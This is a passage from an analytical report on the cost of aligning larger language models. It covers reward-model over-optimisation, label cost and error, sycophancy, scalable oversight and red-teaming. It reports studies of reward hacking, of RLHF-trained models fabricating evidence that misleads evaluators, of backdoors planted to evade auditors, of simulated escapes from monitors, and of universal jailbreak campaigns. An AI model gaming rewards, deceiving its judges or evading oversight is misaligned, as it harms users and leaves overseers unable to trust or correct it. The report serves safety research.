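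### The laws of over-optimisation

Measuring true quality at every stage of training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, called proxies, on 90,000 of them. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

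They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays as it is and the proxy picks the highest-scoring of n answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. For both, they measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

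Here α and β are fitted coefficients, unrelated to the scaling exponents of costs. α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it as d grows. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

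True quality peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, that means α − 2βd = 0. For reinforcement learning, it means α − β log d − β = 0. Solving these gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

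Suppose, as an invented example, that the coefficients for reinforcement learning are α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. Quality peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55, with a gain of 2.2. If training continues to d ≈ 20, the policy is no better than when it started, although its proxy score may still be rising. If a better reward model lowers β by a tenth, to 0.27, the peak moves to d ≈ 10.3 and the gain there rises by 26%, to 2.8. In best-of-n sampling, the same change in β would raise the maximum gain by only 11%.

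Collecting new labels during training can also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the reward model k times along the way adds βd log k to the gain, if α and β stay the same in every round. In the example, covering the distance of 7.4 in four rounds would raise the gain from 2.2 to 5.3. They did not test this, but it fits Meta's practice of collecting new labels for each version of Llama. A stronger KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so it did not help in the same way.

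### What a larger reward model buys

β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, while α hardly changed in reinforcement learning. Larger reward models therefore allowed more optimisation before the gold score peaked, and the peak was higher. This trend cannot continue forever, because β would reach zero at some finite size and the reward model would then have no exploitable errors. The gold judge was also a model from the same family, only twice the size of the largest proxy. Human judgement may be harder to imitate, and the experiment leaves out the errors people make when labelling.

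Larger reward models also helped in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and scoring it on public tests. The largest gave the best style-corrected scores on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. The benefit of larger reward models was smaller elsewhere, at about 3% on a mathematics test and within 1% on coding.

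Across different families of reward models, size does not reliably predict robustness. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test of eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and one written to exploit the scoring. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in most categories. When the bad answer simply left out caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. A policy trained against that model could learn to sound more certain than it should.

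More labels help slowly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved after that, but they found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They derive that the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

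where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. The data clearly rule out a gain proportional to M, which explained 57% of the variation, or to √M, which explained 80%. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. If the gain is exactly proportional to √log M, doubling the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by less than 3%. They selected among answers from one 4-billion-parameter policy and trained no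 policies, so a developer cannot use their law to work out how many labels a larger policy needs.

### Methods without a reward model

DPO, the method Meta used for Llama 3, has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but over-optimisation still happens. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings for how far the policy could move. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

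As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. In the runs that let the model drift furthest from its starting point, performance peaked after a quarter of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO.

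These methods score an answer using the policy's own probabilities, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. The result is therefore consistent with the benefit that Gao and colleagues found from larger reward models, but it does not show that a larger policy is safer against a fixed reward model. A developer using DPO gets a reward model of matching size without training another network. However, the preference pairs may come from an older model, so they can still fail to represent the current policy's answers.

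### Larger policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit a reward model's errors noticeably faster than a smaller one. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, first with a proxy reward model of 12 million parameters and then with one of 3 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The researchers suggest that a larger policy may simply be better at imitating the human answers it started from. They tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that their scaling laws may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

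More recent work extends the comparison to 32 billion parameters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered medical questions, and the small model GPT-4o-mini checked the answers against a list of criteria. A panel of three much stronger models checked the same answers. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores. But as training went on, it rejected a growing share of the criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini, and that share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, reports less exploitation in larger policies, but the exploitation rate at 32 billion parameters was still 11.9% with clean data and the better of two reward designs.

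Hou and colleagues tested policies of up to 200 billion parameters. The gain fell from 4.4% to 1.9% with a 32-billion-parameter reward model, which may have been too small for the largest policy. But the gain also shrank as the policy grew when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, the same size as the largest policy.

Larger policies may also have had less to gain. On the three tests that Hou and colleagues averaged, the 9-billion-parameter policy scored 32.3% before RLHF, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. If RLHF removed the same share of errors at every size, the 200-billion-parameter policy's gain of 1.9 points would mean it started at about 71%. Hou and colleagues give starting scores only for the smallest policy, but 71% seems too high for a 2024 model on tests this hard. Having less room to improve probably explains part of the decline in gains,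 and would also explain why the smallest policy gained only 1.2 points on an easier mathematics test, where it started at 85.3%. It is unlikely to explain the whole decline unless the errors that remain in a larger model are also harder to fix.

The result is also weak evidence about preferences, because the reward model learned these tasks from labels of right and wrong. For the 9-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with the 32-billion-parameter one raised the average over five tests of these tasks from 52.3% to 53.5%, compared with 50.7% before RLHF. But the smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, which measures how well answers match general preferences. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the preference data.

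Extra compute also had limited benefits. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one gave most of the available improvement, and going from 8 to 16 added little. On AlignBench, 16 samples made performance clearly worse. Over more than 200,000 training prompts, the reward kept rising, but most test scores levelled off early.

### Judges that write their verdicts

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of both the reward model and the policy on creative writing, a task with no right answers. Their generative reward models, or judges, read two stories and wrote which was better instead of giving a numerical score. Some answered directly and others reasoned first. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies 0.6 to 8 billion. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the policies' stories on the Elo scale used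 in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy, at 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak but declined soonest. It peaked around step 130 of about 460, and the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training. During the 4-billion-parameter policy's decline, its gold rating fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from the judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,971 on a separate scale.

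This looks like larger policies exploiting a fixed judge sooner, but Raychev and colleagues say their curves do not identify a mechanism or prove that a larger policy is harmful in itself. Each curve comes from a single training run. With a direct judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450 and reached the highest rating among the leading configurations. The early decline therefore depended on how the judge worked or was trained, as well as on the size of the policy.

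Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, direct judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gave peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. Among judges that reasoned, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one. A formula fitted to all the runs estimates a gain of 136 Elo points for each doubling of a direct judge's size and 176 for each doubling of the size of the policy it trains. The formula adds the two effects, so it assumes that a larger judge helps every policy equally and cannot show whether larger policies need larger judges.

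The gold ratings may be unreliable. The gold judge learned from Reddit votes, matched 79% of the votes on new pairs, and came from the same model family as the policies. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained by a direct judge in 42, which is close to chance. In one configuration, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories opened with the same line. Human readers would surely penalize this repetition more than the gold judge did.

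### Improving each model separately

Raychev and colleagues also found that the more accurate judge may not be the better one to train with. Judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. In another experiment, a partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. A developer who chooses a reward model by its test accuracy may therefore choose the wrong one. Finding the right one takes trial runs with the policy itself, which cost more as the policy grows.

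*It Takes Two* (2024) describes a related problem, in which further improvements to the reward model and the policy stop improving the result of RLHF. The reward models' scores for the policies' answers disagreed with human preferences 35% of the time. The researchers built an automatic measure of the mismatch between the two models and used it to remove training examples on which they fitted each other badly. The paper reports that this improved RLHF by 4.5% without a larger reward model.

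Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found similar limits at a scale closer to that of commercial models. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they added 5 million new prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked at about step 3,500 and then fell. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer that was supposed to be the best available. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and exploited the scoring.

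They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards and started training with mathematics and coding. Overall scores rose by 1.1 points for both a 25-billion-parameter and a 150-billion-parameter model, and by 1.2 and 1.4 points respectively on a harder test. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results. The researchers selected the prompts with the smaller model and reused them for the larger one, so selection took no more compute for the larger model.

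How long scores kept improving also depended on the source of the reward. On tasks where a program could check the answer, scores improved throughout training. With a generative reward model that could see the correct answer, they improved until about step 2,800. With an ordinary reward model, they started to fall after about step 2,100. Few safety questions, however, have answers that a program can check.

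### The size and cost of a sufficient reward model

None of these researchers measured the smallest reward model that brings policies of different sizes to the same true quality, so the exponent relating reward model size to policy size is unknown. Gao and colleagues' results suggest it could be close to zero, since the larger policy exploited a fixed proxy no more than the smaller one did. The early peaks that Raychev and colleagues found suggest it could be higher, at least for some judges. No experiment shows that the reward model has to grow faster than the policy. These researchers also didn't measure refusals of harmful requests, so applying their results to safety training is an extrapolation.

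A reward model several times larger than the policy would still use little compute compared with pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT policy, the reinforcement learning episodes took at most 0.3% of pretraining compute. A reward model and critic as large as the policy would have raised this to about 0.6%. If both had been 3.5 times the policy's size, as Raychev and colleagues' largest judge was relative to their 4-billion-parameter policy, it would have been about 1.3%. The exponent for compute per token would exceed 1 only if larger policies needed a higher ratio of reward model size to policy size.

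A reward model normally starts from a pretrained language model, so the developer of the largest model would have to pretrain an even larger one to get a reward model bigger than the policy. Pretraining a model 3.5 times as large would take about 12 times the compute if the training text grew in proportion. In practice, that developer will use a reward model no larger than the policy, and any further improvement has to come from new labels on the policy's current answers, better-chosen prompts or automatic checks.

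## The cost of human judgement on work that is hard to check

More labels improve a reward model only if the people giving them can tell which answer is better. Judging a short summary takes a minute, but judging a long proof or a large program takes hours, expert knowledge or help from software. Compute figures don't include the cost of this checking. The price of a label depends on the task, not on model size, but developers build larger models partly to take on harder tasks, so label prices and model size tend to rise together.

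The human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study earned $150 an hour. At that rate, a pair of answers that took eight hours to judge would cost $1,200 to label, about 1,800 times the $0.67 quoted earlier for an ordinary pair. At $1,200 each, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost $1.7 billion, which no developer would pay. The roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance would cost $2.4 million, which a large developer can afford. But with so few labels, the error rate matters a great deal.

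### Price and error rate together

Suppose that a label costs p and is wrong with probability e. Count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1, so that the average label is worth 1 − 2e. Over n labels the signal adds up to n(1 − 2e), while random noise grows only as √n. The number of labels needed for a given ratio of signal to noise therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², and the price of as much signal as one errorless label carries is roughly

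cost = p / (1 − 2e)²

| Error rate | Labels needed to match one errorless label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

The formula overstates the cost when errors are rare, because the noise shrinks too. It also assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They were paid $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In one setting, before the model had any RLHF training, they were wrong 42.9% of the time. The average judgement then cost $2.36 and carried 2% of the signal of an error-free one, so the equivalent of one error-free judgement cost about $117.

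Slower labels could have been cheaper after accounting for errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. If spending five times as much time and pay on each judgement had cut the error rate to 10% (an invented figure), each judgement would have cost about $12, and the equivalent of an errorless one would have cost about $18.

### When training makes errors harder to see

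Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF itself makes answers harder to judge. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about stories from a reading test called QuALITY, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems from the APPS set. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check people's judgements against them.

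For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. They then hired 35 people to evaluate the reading answers and 10 computing students to evaluate the programs. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

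| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The evaluators kept up their effort. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the answers written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. After RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. The programming model produced tangled code that could pass every test an evaluator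 tried and still be wrong.

By the formula above, the cost of getting as much signal as one errorless label provides rose from about $70 to about $1,760 in the reading task with the general reward model. In programming, the number of labels needed rose from 7 to 135. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, so collecting more of their labels would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

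These increases are probably too large to apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could teach the policy little except how to sound right.

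Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the policy and the reward model the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the other changes, the model learned little. However, its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

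The replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the full text. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers say that truncation is common in RLHF software, and that they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real labellers have no time to check long documents. The second point reasonably describes cheap labelling, but it means the experiment tests what happens when nobody supplying the reward can check the answer, which a developer can pay to avoid. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled, but their error rates don't show how often normal training would mislead people. Both models had 7 billion parameters, so the results also don't show how the problem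 changes with size.

### Sycophancy and model size

Labellers tend to share the mistake of favouring sycophantic responses, which agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Buying more labels from the same people would not average out this shared error.

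Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views, a form of sycophancy, in tests of Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Later papers disagree about what Perez and colleagues found on RLHF. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) states in one place that RLHF increased sycophancy, and in another that RLHF did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) states that RLHF made no difference.

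Wei and colleagues extended the size comparison to Google's PaLM models, using questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no agreed answer. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions raised sycophancy by 26.0%, more than either increase in size. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. If so, part of the trend reflects reading ability rather than a stronger tendency to agree with users. A short extra round of training on synthetic examples reduced sycophancy at every size.

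On questions that do have a right answer, more recent work mostly finds that larger models are better at resisting a user's wrong opinion. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), such opinions lowered the accuracy of every model tested, but larger models kept more of their correct answers. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models in longer conversations and found that size and training in reasoning strengthened resistance, while alignment training weakened it. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that resistance rose roughly with the logarithm of size in Qwen models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Images may be an exception. Canale cites a preprint in which sycophancy about pictures rose from 72.4% to 95.3% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of one Qwen model.

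Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by measuring two quantities, both in log-odds, on multiple-choice questions. The lead is how strongly a model prefers its own answer to the one a user will suggest, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so it can switch less often just because it started out more certain.

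In their tests, larger models did little better on either quantity. A plain suggestion from the user shifted Llama 3.1 models by 2 to 4 units at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model had a typical lead of 3.5 units before post-training, less than the 8-billion-parameter model's 5.0 after it. Larger models did give more weight to a professor's claim, relative to the same claim from the user, than smaller ones did.

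All four pretrained models in the main experiments already deferred to a claim in the prompt, but giving way in conversation mostly appeared after post-training. When a user replied that an answer didn't seem right, without offering a reason or an alternative, pretrained models usually kept their answer, while post-trained models often dropped it, even when they had been confident. If the user named a different answer, post-trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

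More preference training did not have a consistent effect. OLMo 2 models gave way more often with each stage of post-training. Tülu 3 models gave way most often after learning to imitate example conversations, and less often after preference training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a 52-billion-parameter model gave more biased feedback on users' work and changed its answers to suit them more often as reinforcement learning progressed, but showed no clear trend in repeating their mistakes.

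Sycophancy persists in newer models. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users so much that it became unreliable. *FIGS* (2026) reports that eight current models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of its tests of sycophancy in conversation. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. Instructing Astra to put accuracy first cut that to 3.1%, but raised its failure rate on separate tests for coldness towards users who deserve support from 0.9% to 15.5%.

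Successive versions don't improve steadily either. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 on a 10-point scale, where lower is better, and Opus 5 at 1.77. Differences between generations combine changes in size, data and training, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Overall, the training recipe seems to matter more than parameter count.

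### Helping the judge

If people cannot check an answer unaided, a developer can pay for help with checking instead of for more labels. A critic model, for example, points out possible errors for a person to verify. Other systems break the task into smaller parts or write tests for a program. These methods differ from AI-written labels, the cheaper substitute discussed earlier, because a person still makes the decision.

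The cost formula gives a rough value for such help. If a critic had cut the error rate in Wen and colleagues' reading task from 42.9% to 30%, the number of judgements needed to match one errorless judgement would have fallen from about 50 to about 6. The developer could then have paid up to $16 per judgement for the critic before losing money. A model's comments on a few pages of text cost far less than that. But a critic might also mislead evaluators. Wen and colleagues note that most research on assisting evaluators had not tested that assistance on subtle, misleading errors, which RLHF made more common in their experiment.

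In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. A judge too weak to find a flaw in an argument may still recognise it when the opposing model points it out. According to Canale's review, stronger debaters improved the accuracy of AI judges only modestly.

Another approach is to accept poor labels. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The hope is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and will learn the intended task without copying its supervisor's errors. Canale calls the result a partial success, in which weak supervisors drew out only part of the strong model's capability. This approach would make labels cheaper, but a developer without a trustworthy answer key couldn't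 tell how much capability was missing or which errors the model had copied.

Larger models may be easier to oversee if the tools are good enough. Canale cites a preprint on Llama 3 models that developers supervised with a lie detector. When the detector caught 99% of lies, the share of deception that went undetected fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. The trend held only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and it was sensitive to changes in the data.

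### Oversight as a contest between models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in capability between the overseer and the system it watches. They set language models against each other in four games, with one side trying to get away with something and the other trying to stop it. Each model got two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary. The overseer's chance of winning is

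P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_adversary − E_overseer)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo, taken from a public chatbot ranking. A gap of 400 points in general Elo means that people prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. In their formula, Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game is flat below a minimum level of general ability, rises in a straight line above it, and levels off once a model has mastered the game.

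| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden enemy | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a flaw planted in a program | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

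Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the others, but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The success rates are estimates from the fitted lines, and they already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to work, and three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time.

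The fitted lines also show what happens if a developer keeps the gap constant while both models improve. Let g be the overseer's general Elo, Δ the gap, and m_O and m_A the slopes for overseer and adversary. On the sloping part of both lines,

overseer's lead = c + (m_O − m_A)·g − m_A·Δ

where c is a constant for the game. If overseers gain more from general ability than adversaries do, the same gap becomes safer as models improve. In Backdoor Code, where adversaries gain more, it becomes more dangerous. The reason there was fairly mundane. Stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no better at escaping detection.

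The capability gap therefore matters more than the size of the overseen model, and a developer can limit the gap by training overseers that are not far behind the models they oversee. Engels and colleagues did not measure how much compute or human time this would take. The games are also simple stand-ins. The researchers told the adversaries to misbehave, the planted flaws were often obvious to people, and success at role-playing an escape is not evidence that a model could carry one out. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, so applying the lines to current models requires extrapolation.

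### Limits of judges and limits of the method

Casper and colleagues argued in 2023 that RLHF has some fundamental problems that better practice within the method will not fix. Whether they are right depends partly on whether a failure comes from the human judges or from the training.

Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect judge with a perfect one by rewarding their models for actual correctness, and left the rest of the training unchanged. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the reinforcement learning algorithm was not the source of the problem. Chandna and colleagues kept an imperfect reward model and got most of the improvement with an ordinary fix, which was to let both the reward model and the policy read the story.

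Over-optimisation can happen even without labelling errors, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the labels were all correct by the experiment's own standard. It comes from learning a reward from a finite number of examples. More labels and larger reward models reduce it, so a developer can manage it by spending more on them.

Changes to training can also correct a known bias in the judges. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that RLHF increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are over-represented among the base model's high-reward answers. It also derives the smallest change to the usual RLHF result that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. This change would still leave the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models, and the developer has to know about the bias and be able to measure it first.

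Casper and colleagues' claim is most convincing for errors that judges share and nobody has noticed. RLHF learns what is correct only from those judges' labels, as do DPO and any other method trained on them. A developer can get more information from outside the method by using more time, better experts, critics or automatic checks, so a "fundamental" problem may still be solvable. But if labellers do no better than chance even with that help, the alignment burden measured in labels is infinite for a model of any size.

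## Human red-teaming: the effort to find failures in larger models

Human red-teaming needs people to devise attacks and to judge whether they worked. Compute adds little to the cost, since running a 52-billion-parameter model on a 1,000-token conversation takes about 10^14 operations, which costs well under a cent. Model size therefore affects the cost mainly by changing how many attempts it takes to find a failure and how much expertise each attempt requires.

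### The bill for one campaign

A red-teaming campaign has fixed costs for recruiting attackers and giving them access to the model. The developer then pays for making and grading every attempt, and for repairing and retesting every distinct failure. If n attempts reveal k distinct failures,

cost per failure = F/k + (n/k)·(a + g) + r

where F is the fixed cost, a is the price of an attempt, g is the price of grading it, and r is the price of a repair, including the retest.

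*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports what Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack its models. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attempt. At those rates, the 38,961 attempts cost between $58,000 and $74,000. The attackers considered about 35% of their attempts successful, so each success cost roughly $4 to $5. Nearly half of the attempts targeted a single model, because Anthropic also used them to collect preference labels for RLHF. At each turn, the attackers saw two answers and picked the more harmful one.

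Raters often disagreed about how successful an attack had been. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated the attacker's success. Their agreement with one another and with the attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. The researchers also doubted that crowdworkers could tell whether an answer about explosives or drugs was accurate enough to be dangerous.

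Public contests reduce the cost of grading by using experts only for disputed cases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest with 22 models, in which automated systems made the first judgement and experts from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, handled appeals. Success rates from contests depend on what the organisers count. In the contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging. A participant who succeeds once in ten attempts and submits only that success has a success rate of 100% per submission but 10% per attempt.

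Even experts can misjudge a failure at first. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team initially thought both were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the two with another type of attack, and the combination worked about half the time.

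Repairs can also be hard to verify. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, one method that works across a range of harmful requests, against the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from verifying the final version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers its next model, describes a cycle of reproducing, mitigating and retesting reported jailbreaks, and this cycle continues after release.

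### Safer model or weaker search

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, finding a failure takes 1/p attempts on average. A safer model and a less skilled attacker both lower p, so a rise in hours per failure could come from either.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested four commercial models with both random and expert-designed combinations of known attacks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4.5, and 500 expert-guided ones produced 385. If each jailbreak was a separate attack, the success rate was 6% for random search and 77% with expert guidance. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 2% and 46%. A developer who replaced the experts with random search would need 12 times as many attempts to find each failure on Grok and about 26 times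 as many on Gemini, although neither model would be safer.

A large campaign can also miss whole categories of failure. Anthropic staff informally found a class of successful attacks that was absent from the crowdworkers' 38,961 attempts. The crowdworkers also never tried to get harmful code, although the models were trained partly on code. Some reused one template with different words because Mechanical Turk, where most of them worked, paid by the task.

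Using two independent teams helps show whether a low failure count reflects a safer model or a weaker search. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ failures, and m of these are the same, the total number of failures is roughly n₁n₂/m. For example, if each team finds 20 failures and 10 are shared, the estimated total is about 40. If only 2 are shared, the estimate rises to 200, which would mean most failures remain undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. The method underestimates the total when some failures are much easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Using a second team also roughly doubles the cost of the search.

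FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A search that finds nothing only puts an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the true success rate of such attempts is probably below 0.3%, but that limit doesn't apply to attacks outside FAR.AI's collection.

### Three studies of model size

Ganguli and colleagues compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions. The first was a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt. The second had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour in its prompt. The third generated 16 answers and used a preference model (a reward model trained on earlier attacks) to select the least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF using the same preference model.

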